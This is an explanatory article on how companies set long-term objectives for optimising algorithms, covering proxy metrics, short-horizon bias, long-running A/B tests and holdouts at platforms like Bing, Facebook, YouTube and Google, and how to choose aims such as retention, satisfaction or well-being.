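# Setting Long-Term Goals for Optimising Algorithms

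## What it means to set a long-term objective

An optimising algorithm is a computer program that chooses among options to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. That quantity is the program's objective, and people decide what goes into it before they train or deploy the program. Companies use such programs to rank search results, recommend films, set prices and pick products to stock. Most objectives consist of outcomes that a company can record within hours or days, such as clicks, orders or minutes watched. The results that managers and customers care about often take months to appear, and some leave no record at all. Setting a long-term objective means deciding which of those later results matters and including it, or the best available stand-in for it, in the quantity that the program optimises.

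"Algorithms Need Managers, Too", a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Luca, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, gives managers practical advice on setting objectives for algorithms. It warns that algorithms are literal and optimise only what the objective specifies, ignoring even needs that any employee would take for granted. It also calls algorithms myopic, because the available data mostly concern short-term outcomes and algorithms favour whatever scores well on those. The article recommends listing every goal, including "soft" ones that are hard to measure, and specifying long-term goals when setting the objective.

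The article gives the example of a consumer-goods company. According to summaries, the company used an algorithm to pick a fast-selling product from China to sell in the United States. Sales were strong at first, but then many customers returned the product, and their dissatisfaction hurt the brand and the company's wider sales. *How to manage algorithms* (2021), a short online summary of the article, adds the example of a website whose algorithm maximises click-throughs. Low-quality click-bait fills the pages and clicks rise, but customer satisfaction may fall.

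The retailer's program found a product that sold quickly, as its objective required, and nothing in it malfunctioned. A single case shows how the problem can arise, but a manager cannot infer from it how common the problem is or whether a human buyer would have passed over the same product.

### From a decision to an optimisation problem

The retailer first asked, in ordinary language, which products it should sell. Somebody has to turn that question into numbers before a program can work on it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the term "problem formulation" for translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. In its example, a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, so it predicts the probability that a borrower will miss a payment.

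For the retailer the translation might run as follows; the details are invented for illustration. The options are several thousand products that suppliers offer. The company has records of products it sold in the past, with their prices, categories, ratings and weekly sales. These records are the training data, the past examples from which a statistical model estimates relationships. An analyst chooses a prediction target, the outcome that the model will estimate for each new product: say, units sold in the first four weeks. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions come close to the recorded sales. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a standard textbook's account of this step as a search for parameters θ that reduce a cost function J(θ). Here the cost could be the average squared error:

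J(θ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

where n is the number of past products, xᵢ describes product i, yᵢ is its recorded four-week sales and f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction.

The program then runs a second optimisation, using the predictions to select the products that maximise the company's objective, perhaps predicted sales multiplied by profit margin, within the limits of the warehouse. Either step can fail separately. The selection may be poor even if the model predicts four-week sales almost perfectly, because neither the prediction target nor the company's objective accounts for returns. Better predictions would, if anything, have ranked the retailer's troublesome product higher.

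Four-week sales are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the aim itself. A proxy can differ from the aim more than its label suggests. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records by Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, in which the factors that best predicted a future stroke included accidental injury and a benign breast lump. The records showed strokes only as billing codes, which a patient gets by having access to care, seeing a doctor and getting the right tests, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

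Early outcomes dominate training data for practical reasons. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click, is a common measure because clicks are often the first step in a user's dealings with a service. Thomas and Uminsky add that short-term quantities are easier to measure, whereas many long-term trends have a mixture of causes.

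Some systems learn from the consequences of their own actions as well as from a fixed set of past cases. Such a system receives a reward, a numerical score for each action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the retailer's system tried out products and received each day's takings as its reward, the choice of reward would determine what the system optimised for, as the choice of target and objective did in the example above. A product returned three weeks later would affect what the system learned only if somebody made the reward depend on returns.

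Before a company releases a new version of a product to everyone, it usually runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about such tests at a workshop. These tests typically last three days to three months. The platforms care most about business outcomes they track quarterly or yearly, and the participants agreed that running tests long enough to observe those outcomes directly would be infeasible. Companies therefore measure a change's short-run effect, which is its effect within an ordinary test, and extrapolate to its long-run effect, which is its effect after some longer period that depends on the product. The workshop's model problem was to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict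 how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later.

An A/B test has its own objective, because the company needs a rule for choosing the winner. Practitioners call a single metric used this way an overall evaluation criterion. The retailer could train its model on sales net of returns but still keep, month after month, whichever version sold most in its first week. Choosing versions this way would gradually undo the effect of the training objective.

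### Where the long term can enter

Most directly, the retailer could change the model's target from units sold after four weeks to units that customers still own after ninety days. The model would then learn whatever distinguishes products that people keep. The drawback is a delay in the data. A product that went on sale last month has no ninety-day record yet, so the model has to learn from older stock.

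The company also needs data for a new target, in this case a record of returns that it can match to the original sales. But collecting more data is not enough by itself. If the company adds complaints about each supplier to the model's inputs but leaves the target at four-week sales, the model will use the complaints only as far as they help predict four-week sales. A product that sells fast and disappoints buyers later will keep its high rank.

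The company could instead keep several predictions and change the formula that combines them:

value of a product = profit on predicted sales − cost of predicted returns + w × predicted satisfaction

The weight w is the amount of profit the company would give up for a unit of satisfaction. Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend objectives of this kind, which weight multiple outcomes by importance. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on e-commerce search, shows how much the stated goal can change such a formula. Its system learns the weights on its predicted scores from whatever ultimate objective the designers name. When the objective was clicks, the score for clicking received a weight of 0.999. When it was purchases, that weight fell to 0.531, and two scores for purchase after a click received 0.357 between them. When it was total sales value, the weight on clicking fell to 0.404, and five purchase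 scores received most of the remainder. All three objectives cover only four days, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the outcome but not of extending the horizon to months.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which draws on practice at the music service Spotify, states that settling on one formula as the overall evaluation criterion generally requires long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that a single criterion may not be enough for a large company with diverse businesses. A complicated criterion also makes it hard for experimenters to understand their results.

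A long-term aim can also enter the learning rule, the procedure by which errors change the model. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix recommendation system that does this. Separate reward models estimate how strongly a short-term event, such as watching a title, is associated with later outcomes, like members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Events with high estimates receive larger weights in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the system adapts more to them. Netflix chose proxies learned from historical data because the true long-term metrics are noisy and arrive late. The rule therefore uses an estimate of long-term value, and any mistake in the historical relationship carries over into training.

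Finally, a manager can adjust the output. Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also advise managers who act on a prediction to allow for how well the algorithm fits their long-term aims. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. In the consumer-goods case, a buyer might have handled a sample, noticed it was flimsy and struck the product off the list.

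### Setting the objective and correcting the output

An objective applies to every choice the program makes, including the many that no person will look at. It also determines which options a person gets to see. A buyer who reviews the top twenty products can remove a bad one, but she will not see a durable, slow-selling product that the program ranked four-thousandth. Because an objective is explicit, colleagues can dispute it before it takes effect, which is harder to do with a hundred separate judgements.

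People who correct an algorithm later can use information that was never in its data. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), which describes a trial at a car-parts retailer, explains that most firms let managers override data-driven tools for this reason. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar view from the platforms, that decision-makers often know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones and that it is appropriate for them to adjust the estimate of its long-run effect accordingly. A correction can also begin the day somebody notices trouble, without a new target, more training or a number for what is at stake.

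People have generally used this discretion poorly in two public-sector settings. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot of two algorithms, one simpler and one more sophisticated, in an inspections department. Both predicted substantially better than the existing practice, but decisions did not improve because inspectors often overrode the recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges made overrides that were no better than random.

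An override may serve a goal the algorithm leaves out, and a score for predictive accuracy will miss that benefit. This is a fair objection to the bail result, but a weaker defence of the inspectors. Kim and colleagues found that the inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other organisational objectives and did not substantially improve on them overall. Neither study tested overrides made for long-term commercial reasons, so the evidence applies to the retailer only indirectly. Still, it suggests that a company should put a foreseeable concern such as returns into the objective when it can, rather than leave it to case-by-case correction, and should keep the manager's veto for what the data cannot show.

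### Deciding the aim and representing it

Specifying a long-term goal involves two tasks that are difficult in different ways. People must first decide what they want. The retailer might care about profit over three years, its reputation, or whether customers are content with what they bought, and these aims can conflict. People must then represent the aim in a system whose data may not contain it, even if everyone agrees on the aim. Collecting more data may help with the second task, but it will not settle a disagreement about the aim. *Building less-flawed metrics* accordingly advises designers to start from their goals and only then consider which properties they want in a metric. It also acknowledges that some problems cannot be solved with metrics.

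The American bank Wells Fargo aimed to build long-term relationships with its customers. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, it measured this by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Intense pressure on staff to raise that number, together with an unethical sales culture, led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts that customers had never agreed to. Although people did the optimising rather than an algorithm, the failure lay in representing a long-term aim with a short-term measure. Stating the long-term aim in the bank's strategy did not protect against this.

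In ordinary projects the two difficulties occur together, and the available data can change the aim. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent working in a corporate data science team. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were looking for a loan. It wanted to keep the dealers as customers, and its managers thought better leads would do that. Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They agreed to define a good lead as one whose purchase a particular dealer could finance, but few dealers shared their approval decisions. The team used credit scores instead, which the company held as rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The common view in the market was that a score above 500 greatly improved the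 chances of approval, so the task became sorting people into two groups.

Each step made the problem easier to state in numbers and moved it further from the dealers' loyalty. This change can go unnoticed because of how organisations divide the work. *FairTargetSim* (2024) remarks that developers may take the definition of a target as given, while managers outside the technical process may not understand what it implies. At CarCorp, the models did little better than a coin flip on leads whose score range straddled 500, and the company halted the project. The business analyst attributed the failure to the many causes of bad credit, which the data could not capture. His explanation dealt with the credit-score task and no longer considered what would keep a dealer as a customer.

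## Short-horizon bias: its sources and how often it changes the decision

Short-horizon bias is the tendency of an optimising system to choose the option that does best over the period its objective covers when another would do better over the period the company or its users care about. Leaving later results out of the objective does harm when it changes the decision in this way. But if the products that sell fastest in four weeks are also the ones customers keep, the retailer loses nothing by ignoring returns.

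Suppose a shop's program compares two promotions (the figures are invented). Promotion X earns £1,000 straight away but annoys some buyers, and 30 customers never return. Promotion Y earns £600 and loses 3 customers. A program that maximises immediate earnings picks X. If each lost customer would have brought in another £50 later, the full totals are:

X: 1,000 − 30 × 50 = −500

Y: 600 − 3 × 50 = 450

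Which promotion is better depends on v, the value of a lost customer. The two are equal when 1,000 − 30v = 600 − 3v, which gives v = 400/27, or about £14.80. Above that value, Y is better. At £10 per customer, X is still better, at £700 against £570, so the program is right to choose it even though it ignores £300 of lost business.

The length of the comparison matters too. Suppose the £50 would have arrived as £5 a month for ten months. The running totals are then:

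| Months after the promotion | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 850 | 585 |
| 2 | 700 | 570 |
| 3 | 550 | 555 |
| 6 | 100 | 510 |
| 10 | −500 | 450 |

X leads for almost three months, so any test that ends sooner will favour it. Experimenters would call the gain or loss from choosing X over Y a treatment effect. Here the effect starts at +£400 and ends at −£950, a sign reversal.

### Where the bias comes from

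The shop's records may not show the thirty departures. Customers rarely say that they are leaving, so the shop sees only that their orders have stopped, and by then it is hard to connect this to a promotion several months earlier. A model that learns from these records has no evidence that X is costly.

Even when the records contain later behaviour, the learning rule may not use it. *Push Notifications*, a practitioner's guide to phone alerts, reports a finding from Twitter that most recommendation engines over-optimise for immediate responses and so reduce long-term satisfaction. The guide explains that an irrelevant alert may lead the user to disable notifications or uninstall the app, after which the company can no longer send that user useful alerts. If a system's reward for each alert is whether the user tapped it, that loss never counts against the alert that caused it. Some learning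 methods count later rewards, reduced by a discount factor, which this system in effect sets to zero.

Short experiments can bring the bias back after engineers have dealt with it in training, as with the retailer's first-week comparisons. Managers may also have their own reasons to stop experiments early. *Optimizing for the wrong thing* (2023), a short commentary, describes a hypothetical executive whose bonus depends on next quarter's advertising revenue. The executive adds advertisements, revenue rises, and customers gradually leave over the following years. By then the executive has often changed jobs, and nobody can easily prove what caused the decline. This is a plausible reason why a firm might keep using short tests even when its staff understand their weakness.

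Some systems learn from people's judgements instead of sales or clicks. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer immediately after reading it can judge whether the answer is clear and convincing, but not whether the advice will work. Better record-keeping will not correct this bias, because the rater does not yet know the result. A company therefore has to identify the source of the bias before it chooses a remedy.

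### Proxies that fail at every horizon

A longer window corrects a measure only if the harm eventually shows up in it. That would not happen with the stroke records described earlier, because another ten years of billing codes would still mostly identify people who use a lot of health care.

Content ranking has a similar problem. Most large platforms order the items in a feed mainly by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, comment or keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, many of whom had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were more likely than average to call posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, "bad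 for the world" and less likely to call them good. If such posts hold attention as well in the second year as in the first week, a two-year experiment that measures viewing time will favour them just as a one-week experiment would.

A change at YouTube in 2012 shows how easily people can confuse the two problems. The company switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that YouTube reported a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term increase in retention. YouTube improved this delayed outcome by switching to an early measure closer to what viewers valued, rather than by extending its horizon, since it can record watch time within minutes of the click.

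A company can distinguish too short a horizon from a poor measure by keeping the same measure and extending the test. If the ranking of the options reverses, the original horizon was too short. If the measure still favours an option that people say they regret, the company needs to measure something else. Click-bait can involve both faults. Clicks per visit may stay high indefinitely while the number of visits slowly falls, so a longer test would reveal the problem only if it also counted visits.

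### How often effects change sign

Sigerson and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence in their workshop paper of August 2026. The organisers drafted propositions from published evidence and their own experience. The 26 participants spent eight hours discussing and refining them, then worked with the organisers on the final wording. The paper lists public evidence for each proposition where any exists and adds what participants reported from their own companies. It records what experienced practitioners agree on, but does not count reversals in a sample of experiments.

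Most participants did not consider sign reversals a common problem. They agreed that short-run and long-run effects typically have the same sign, and that the public literature probably overstates reversals because they make more interesting stories. Google researchers found that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to the direction of the long-run effect, and a Netflix review of 200 tests suggests the same. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

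Microsoft's criterion is demanding because it requires clear results both early and later. It would not count a change that looked clearly beneficial at first and later proved useless, although the company might well have launched it. It also would not count a faint early gain followed by a clear loss.

Long-running comparisons with chronological feeds are another way to check for short-horizon bias. If ranking by predicted engagement increased activity at first but wore down users' goodwill, users with chronological feeds should eventually become the more active group. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept such groups for months or years, and that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In one Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In similar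 experiments in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent over three months by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter set up a chronological group in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that its members viewed about 38 per cent fewer items a day.

These results count against the idea that engagement ranking generally sacrifices later use for early use. They do not show that predicted engagement is enough by itself, because the feeds were also ranked using many other terms, including measures of quality. The experiments also measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who produce the posts.

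Participants at the 2026 workshop said reversals are more common for three kinds of change. One is a change to signals of content quality or relevance. Another is "hyper-monetization" in games, in which a company raises revenue quickly by charging players more aggressively and then loses players, much as the shop does with promotion X. The paper cites no public experiment on games, so this case is based on the participants' work experience.

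The remaining case is pricing goods that expire, such as a night's accommodation on Airbnb. The best price for a night depends on its lead days, the number of days left before the stay. A pricing method that charges more early on and lowers the price as the date approaches could look poor in a short test, because the test would include the bookings lost at the high price but end before the later sales. The sign can reverse here without any customer becoming disillusioned, because the short test covers an unrepresentative part of the selling period. Airbnb typically runs its pricing experiments for four months.

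### Reversals in quality and relevance

The most detailed public record of a quality experiment comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day test on 2.2 million users between January and March 2011. Bing deliberately gave half of them results from an older, worse ranking model. For the query "yahoo email", for example, the older model put Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and an encyclopaedia entry, instead of the mail page the user probably wanted.

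The researchers tracked sessions per user, where a session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. They expected this number to fall quickly, but it rose for the first three days and then gradually declined. The decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. On the first day, users with the worse results were working harder, making 3.66 different queries per session against 3.57 for the others. A company that counted more queries as success would have concluded that the worse model was better.

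The average effect over the whole test was small. Users with the worse model searched on an average of 4.500 days and the others on 4.515, partly because many common queries still returned the same top results under both models. Song and colleagues therefore examined about 450 queries for which human assessors judged the older model's top three results to be much worse. They followed roughly 5,000 users in each group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Among those who received the bad results, daily sessions fell by 5 per cent within a few days and by as much as 20 per cent at the peak. These users made more distinct queries than the comparison group for six or seven days, then fewer. The share of their searches that were for a known website rose from around 40 per cent to as much as 64 per cent. Song and colleagues infer that people lost confidence in the engine and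 kept using it for easy tasks, possibly taking harder ones to a competitor, though the researchers could not tell from the logs where they went.

The query success rate dropped as soon as Bing's ranking got worse, and it correctly indicated the harm throughout the experiment. The researchers called a query successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. Whether the experiment contained a reversal depends on the measure. Query counts rose and then fell, but the success rate did not reverse. Sessions per user would not meet Microsoft's criterion for a reversal either, because the early rise was not statistically significant.

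Facebook's "minimum integrity holdout" ran for much longer. A holdout is a group of users from whom a company withholds one or more changes to measure their long-term effect. Facebook randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer of its quality rules, and the rules against click-bait and against pages built mainly to carry advertisements turned out to matter most. According to an internal document from 2019, these users were more active on most measures after one month and viewed around 0.4 per cent more items. After two years, they were less active overall than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

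The direction of the change is striking, but the two-year comparison is hard to interpret exactly because companies keep altering their products over such a long period. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long experiments therefore measure the effect of a sequence of changes rather than one fixed change. For example, Facebook's quality rules in the second year may have been more useful than those it withheld in the first month.

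YouTube saw the opposite reversal when it demoted videos it considered "trashy" or similar to tabloid stories. Three weeks later, watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a holdout group. The figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in a 2017 book. A survey of 13 organisations, published in 2019, found that most experiments in the industry lasted two weeks or less. A company that followed this practice and looked only at watch time would have abandoned a change that later increased it.

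All three experiments date from the 2010s, and the products have changed a great deal since then, so the results are more useful as evidence of a mechanism than as estimates for a present-day feed. The Bing study supports that mechanism best because it traces the intermediate steps, from failed searches to extra effort to fewer visits. The published results from Facebook and YouTube include only the early and late totals.

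### Notifications and advertisements

A company can also use up people's attention. For more than a year, Facebook tested a filter that sent users only the notifications it classified as relevant to them. The time people spent on Facebook declined at first, but after a year it had increased relative to the control group, according to the company's 2022 account.

Sending fewer notifications does not always require waiting out an early loss. Meta (2022) describes a model at Instagram, which it also owns, that estimates how much a notification changes a particular user's behaviour. This was a better proxy than the previous model's prediction of whether the user would click. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and observed no decline in engagement. A likely explanation is that many clicks had come from people who would have opened the app anyway, so dropping those notifications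 did not reduce engagement even in the short run.

Google's studies of advertising in search results are the best-known attempt to measure slow changes in behaviour directly. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that people who repeatedly see poor advertisements become less inclined to click on any (ads blindness), while people who see good ones become more inclined to click (ads sightedness). A typical study lasted about three months.

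An ordinary three-month A/B test would not have isolated this change. If one group sees more advertisements than the other, the difference in clicks combines any change in users' habits with the immediate effect of having more to click on. That immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Google therefore showed both groups identical advertisements after the treatment period, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from the groups' earlier experiences.

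The drawback was that no result appeared until the end. The team therefore added another group, drawn afresh each day from users who normally saw the old version. On any given day this group and the long-term treatment group received the same new version, so a difference between them reflected the longer exposure of the treatment group. The researchers could then plot the change in habits as it developed. Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a curve of roughly this form:

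L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−rt))

where L(t) is the change in willingness to click after time t, L∞ is the level at which it eventually settles, and r is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a reversal. If extra advertisements raise clicks per search by 10 per cent at once, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 12 per cent, with half of that fall in the first month, clicks eventually settle at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their original level, a loss of about 3 per cent. But they stay above the original level for roughly two months, so a two-week test would show a sizeable gain.

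Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, find that people's willingness to click on advertisements depends mainly on the quality of those they have previously seen or clicked. Quality covers both an advertisement's relevance and the page it leads to. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a commentary on the research, adds that quantity matters too, because a search engine that shows more advertisements has to include poorer ones, which lowers the average quality. Google reduced the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years and reported benefits for both users and the business. In 2011 it had already changed its advertising auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement.

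These studies are stronger evidence than a simple comparison of early and late revenue, because their design separates changes in habit from everything else that happened in the meantime. However, they come from the company's own advertising group and rely on few observations, since each data point took about three months to produce. The researchers also found the effects of changes to page design much harder to model than those of changes in quality.

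Showing fewer advertisements does not always help in the long run. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which a search engine showed some users fewer of its main advertisements. The effect was also delayed here, but it was harmful: those users came to use the engine less, and the decline lasted. Navdeep Sahni, one of the researchers, infers that people liked the engine less without the advertisements. These results and the earlier ones are compatible if people learn from how useful the advertisements are, since removing helpful ones would then have the opposite effect to removing irrelevant ones.

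### Effects that keep their sign and change in size

Even when a short test gets the sign of an effect right, it can mislead about the size. According to a 2015 account, Pinterest added badges, the small markers that tell app users something new is waiting, and the number of people using the service each day rose by 7 per cent. The company continued the experiment for more than a year, and the effect shrank to 2.5 per cent. Launching the badges was still the right decision if the alternative was to do nothing, but a forecast based on the early figure would have been nearly three times the later effect.

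The error becomes more serious when a company has to choose between two improvements. If Pinterest could have built only one feature, and the alternative would have raised daily use by a steady 4 per cent, the early results would have favoured the badges and the later results the alternative, although both features had positive effects throughout. Counting sign reversals against the existing product would not detect this mistake, or a feature whose benefit exceeds its running costs early on but not later. A longer horizon could therefore change decisions often, even though sign reversals are rare.

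Effects can also grow over time. Participants in the 2026 workshop reported that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half of its eventual size. If the effect follows the same kind of curve that Google found, only about 15 per cent of it has appeared by the end of a seven-day test, and about 28 per cent by the end of a fourteen-day test. A company would get the direction right but might dismiss a valuable change as too small. In an experiment published in 2018, which ran for more than four months, YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, and the resulting increase in daily viewers grew over time. The effects of changing the amount of advertising can develop even more slowly. A long experiment at the radio service Pandora found effects after a year that were more than double those at two months.

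The workshop participants also agreed that an effect often changes in size after the first few days, as users get used to something new. One platform discards the data from those days, but some participants thought that these novelty effects would not usually change the decision.

Small errors may add up without any single test revealing the total effect. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* recommends withholding a whole series of new features from some users. It states that the company's holdouts had revealed cases where experiments with positive results individually had a negative cumulative effect over several months. The page promotes Spotify's commercial testing product and gives no figures for how often this happened. The claim is still plausible, because ten teams might each find that one extra notification a day brings people back, without any of them testing the effect of ten extra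 notifications a day.

### Limits of the evidence on reversals

Few companies have many long experiments to learn from, and the ones they have are unusual. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large in either direction. Companies reserve most long-term holdouts for their most important changes, because withholding a feature for months is costly and complicated.

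This selection makes the true rate of reversals hard to estimate. Teams are especially likely to end a change that looks bad, so they seldom discover that it would have recovered. YouTube kept its demotion of low-quality videos running for three months, and would otherwise not have learned that it raised watch time. Other companies may have ended similar changes in the third week and recorded them as failures. Participants also suspected that researchers prefer to publish reversals, which would make reversals look more common than they are. Nobody has measured either distortion. The workshop paper lists the scarcity of systematic evidence on how effects change over time as an open problem.

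The users in an experiment can also be unrepresentative. A one-week test over-represents frequent users and leaves out anyone who did not visit that week. Occasional customers may react differently to a change, and they may be the ones a company most needs to keep.

Most of the workshop's participants worked for the platforms, including Netflix, Meta, Google and Pinterest. Their agreement is informative because they had access to unpublished experiments that outsiders cannot examine. But they were also assessing a practice their employers depend on. They still had reservations about it, and concluded that nothing can substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

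A more basic limit is that the long experiments mostly record daily users, time spent and revenue. An effect on daily users that keeps its sign for a year is good evidence about the company's business, but much weaker evidence about whether people are glad they used the service. Researchers have occasionally asked about people's lives more directly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a comparison group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, but caution that these results don't prove platforms have no effect on well-being. Effects this small are hard to detect, so a reversal in them would be too.

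The workshop's conclusion also concerns changes that product teams devised and thought worth testing. An optimising algorithm may instead search thousands of options and select those with the most extreme early scores. Early and late results could agree for most options but differ at the top of the list, where the program chooses. Facebook's finding about its most widely seen posts suggests that this can happen, although it compares reach with users' opinions, not later behaviour. The low general rate of reversals is therefore only mildly reassuring for the retailer choosing products to import. Its program selects from the top of a list of predicted sales, and it overlooked poor quality, one of the things the workshop's participants associated with reversals.

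## Identifying the long-term aim

An aim is definite enough to optimise when people with different views of it could examine the same evidence and agree on whether the company had achieved it. The retailer's managers could all agree that "customers should be happy" and still disagree about every product on the list. One manager might call a customer happy if she keeps what she bought, while another looks at whether she orders again.

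### From a wish to a checkable statement

The company can start by following Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's advice to list every goal, including the soft ones. The list should cover the goals of everyone the program affects. At the retailer (the details are again invented), the owners mainly want profit, the buyers mainly want a range that sells, and customers want goods that last and match their description. The softer goals include the brand's reputation and a manageable number of returns for the warehouse staff, who seldom attend the meetings where managers set objectives.

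To turn this list into an aim, the managers must decide whose benefit counts. If they count only current customers, satisfaction can appear to rise because a bad product has driven away the unhappiest buyers. The managers therefore include everyone who bought an imported product, even those who returned it. They also set a minimum level of satisfaction for each product, so that a popular kettle cannot make up for a lamp that nearly all its buyers dislike.

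They then choose an outcome. Repeat orders and star ratings are convenient, but what the managers meant by "happy" was that buyers thought the product was worth the money. Ninety days is long enough for a flimsy household item to break, though a winter coat might need a year. Finally, they state what the company would give up. Without that figure, managers are likely to abandon the aim the first time it conflicts with a sales target. The result might read:

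> Ninety days after delivery, at least 85 per cent of people who bought an imported product, including those who returned it, think it was worth the price. No product falls below 70 per cent. The company will give up as much as 3 per cent of the range's yearly profit to achieve this.

Managers can argue about each number before the program runs and check the result afterwards. They can also test the wording on a case they already understand. The fast-selling product that so many customers returned would almost certainly have fallen below 70 per cent. The program cannot use the statement directly as its objective, because when it picks a product, nobody knows what the buyer will think of that product after ninety days. The company still needs a fair way to survey buyers and a way to weigh this aim against its others.

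### Comparing candidate aims

Companies often consider four broad aims. The table compares them by whether each matters in itself, whether a company can observe it, whether the company's program can affect it, and whether it can increase while people become worse off.

| Candidate aim | Matters in itself? | Observable? | Can the program affect it? | Can it rise while people are worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
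| Profit over a customer's lifetime | To the owners | Only after years | Yes | Yes, if the company overcharges or traps customers |
| Retention | No | Yes, after the stated period | Yes | Yes, through habit, forgetting or lack of choice |
| Reported satisfaction | Partly, as the person's own judgement | Only for people who answer | Yes | Yes, if they have not noticed the harm |
| Well-being | Yes | Roughly, by asking | Usually very little | No, although a poor measure of it can |

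Profit over a customer's lifetime corrects the worst of short-horizon bias, because a customer who leaves in disgust brings in nothing more. In a simple version, a customer yields a profit of m each year, stays from one year to the next with probability r, and the company applies a yearly discount factor d. The expected total is then:

lifetime value = m / (1 − r × d)

With m at £40, r at 0.8 and d at 0.9, a customer is worth about £143. Raising r to 0.9 increases this to about £211. The gain of £68 is the same whether customers stay because the products improved or because the company made its membership harder to cancel. Lifetime profit is a reasonable aim for the owners, but it includes customers' interests only to the extent that serving them is profitable.

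Reported satisfaction is closer to what the retailer meant, but it can still mislead, since a buyer may be delighted with a heater that has a faulty safety switch. Well-being would cover that harm, but a program that picks household goods barely affects how well its customers' lives go. Buyers' delayed judgement is the best of the four for the retailer, provided the retailer treats safety as a separate requirement.

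### Why retention is a poor aim by itself

Retention is attractive because a company can record it accurately and because leaving often reflects a considered decision. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lists long-term retention among the "clear" signals of what users value, alongside survey responses and the settings people choose. It classes clicks, likes and watch time as ambiguous.

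But people can remain customers without benefiting. Suppose someone forgets about an £8 monthly subscription and doesn't open the service for a year. The company counts them as retained, but they have lost £96. The company could count only active users, but that would still include someone who opens an app by reflex and wishes she didn't. It also wouldn't help where customers have no other supplier. The only broadband company in a village will keep nearly all its customers through a year of bad service, so its retention rate is a poor measure of the service's quality.

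Retention can also fall because a product worked. A person who finds a job through a recruitment site has good reason to stop visiting it. If the site's program maximised retention, a slow or poorly matched search would score better than a quick success.

A fall in retention is still a useful warning, especially where customers can switch easily. Moehring and colleagues use it this way, asking platforms to keep the whole product unchanged for a holdout group of users for at least twelve months, and to compare that group's retention with everyone else's after one, six and twelve months. They also ask for surveys of users' experiences and measures of harms or benefits, such as conflict or well-being, which would help show whether the people who stayed were glad they did.

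### What happens when people stop using a service

Experiments that pay people to give up a service test more directly whether using it makes them better off. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time on activities such as watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being.

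After the experiment, participants used Facebook much less and valued it less. Habit may have sustained some of their earlier use, or they may have found that they missed the service less than they expected. Either explanation weakens the case for treating past use as proof of benefit.

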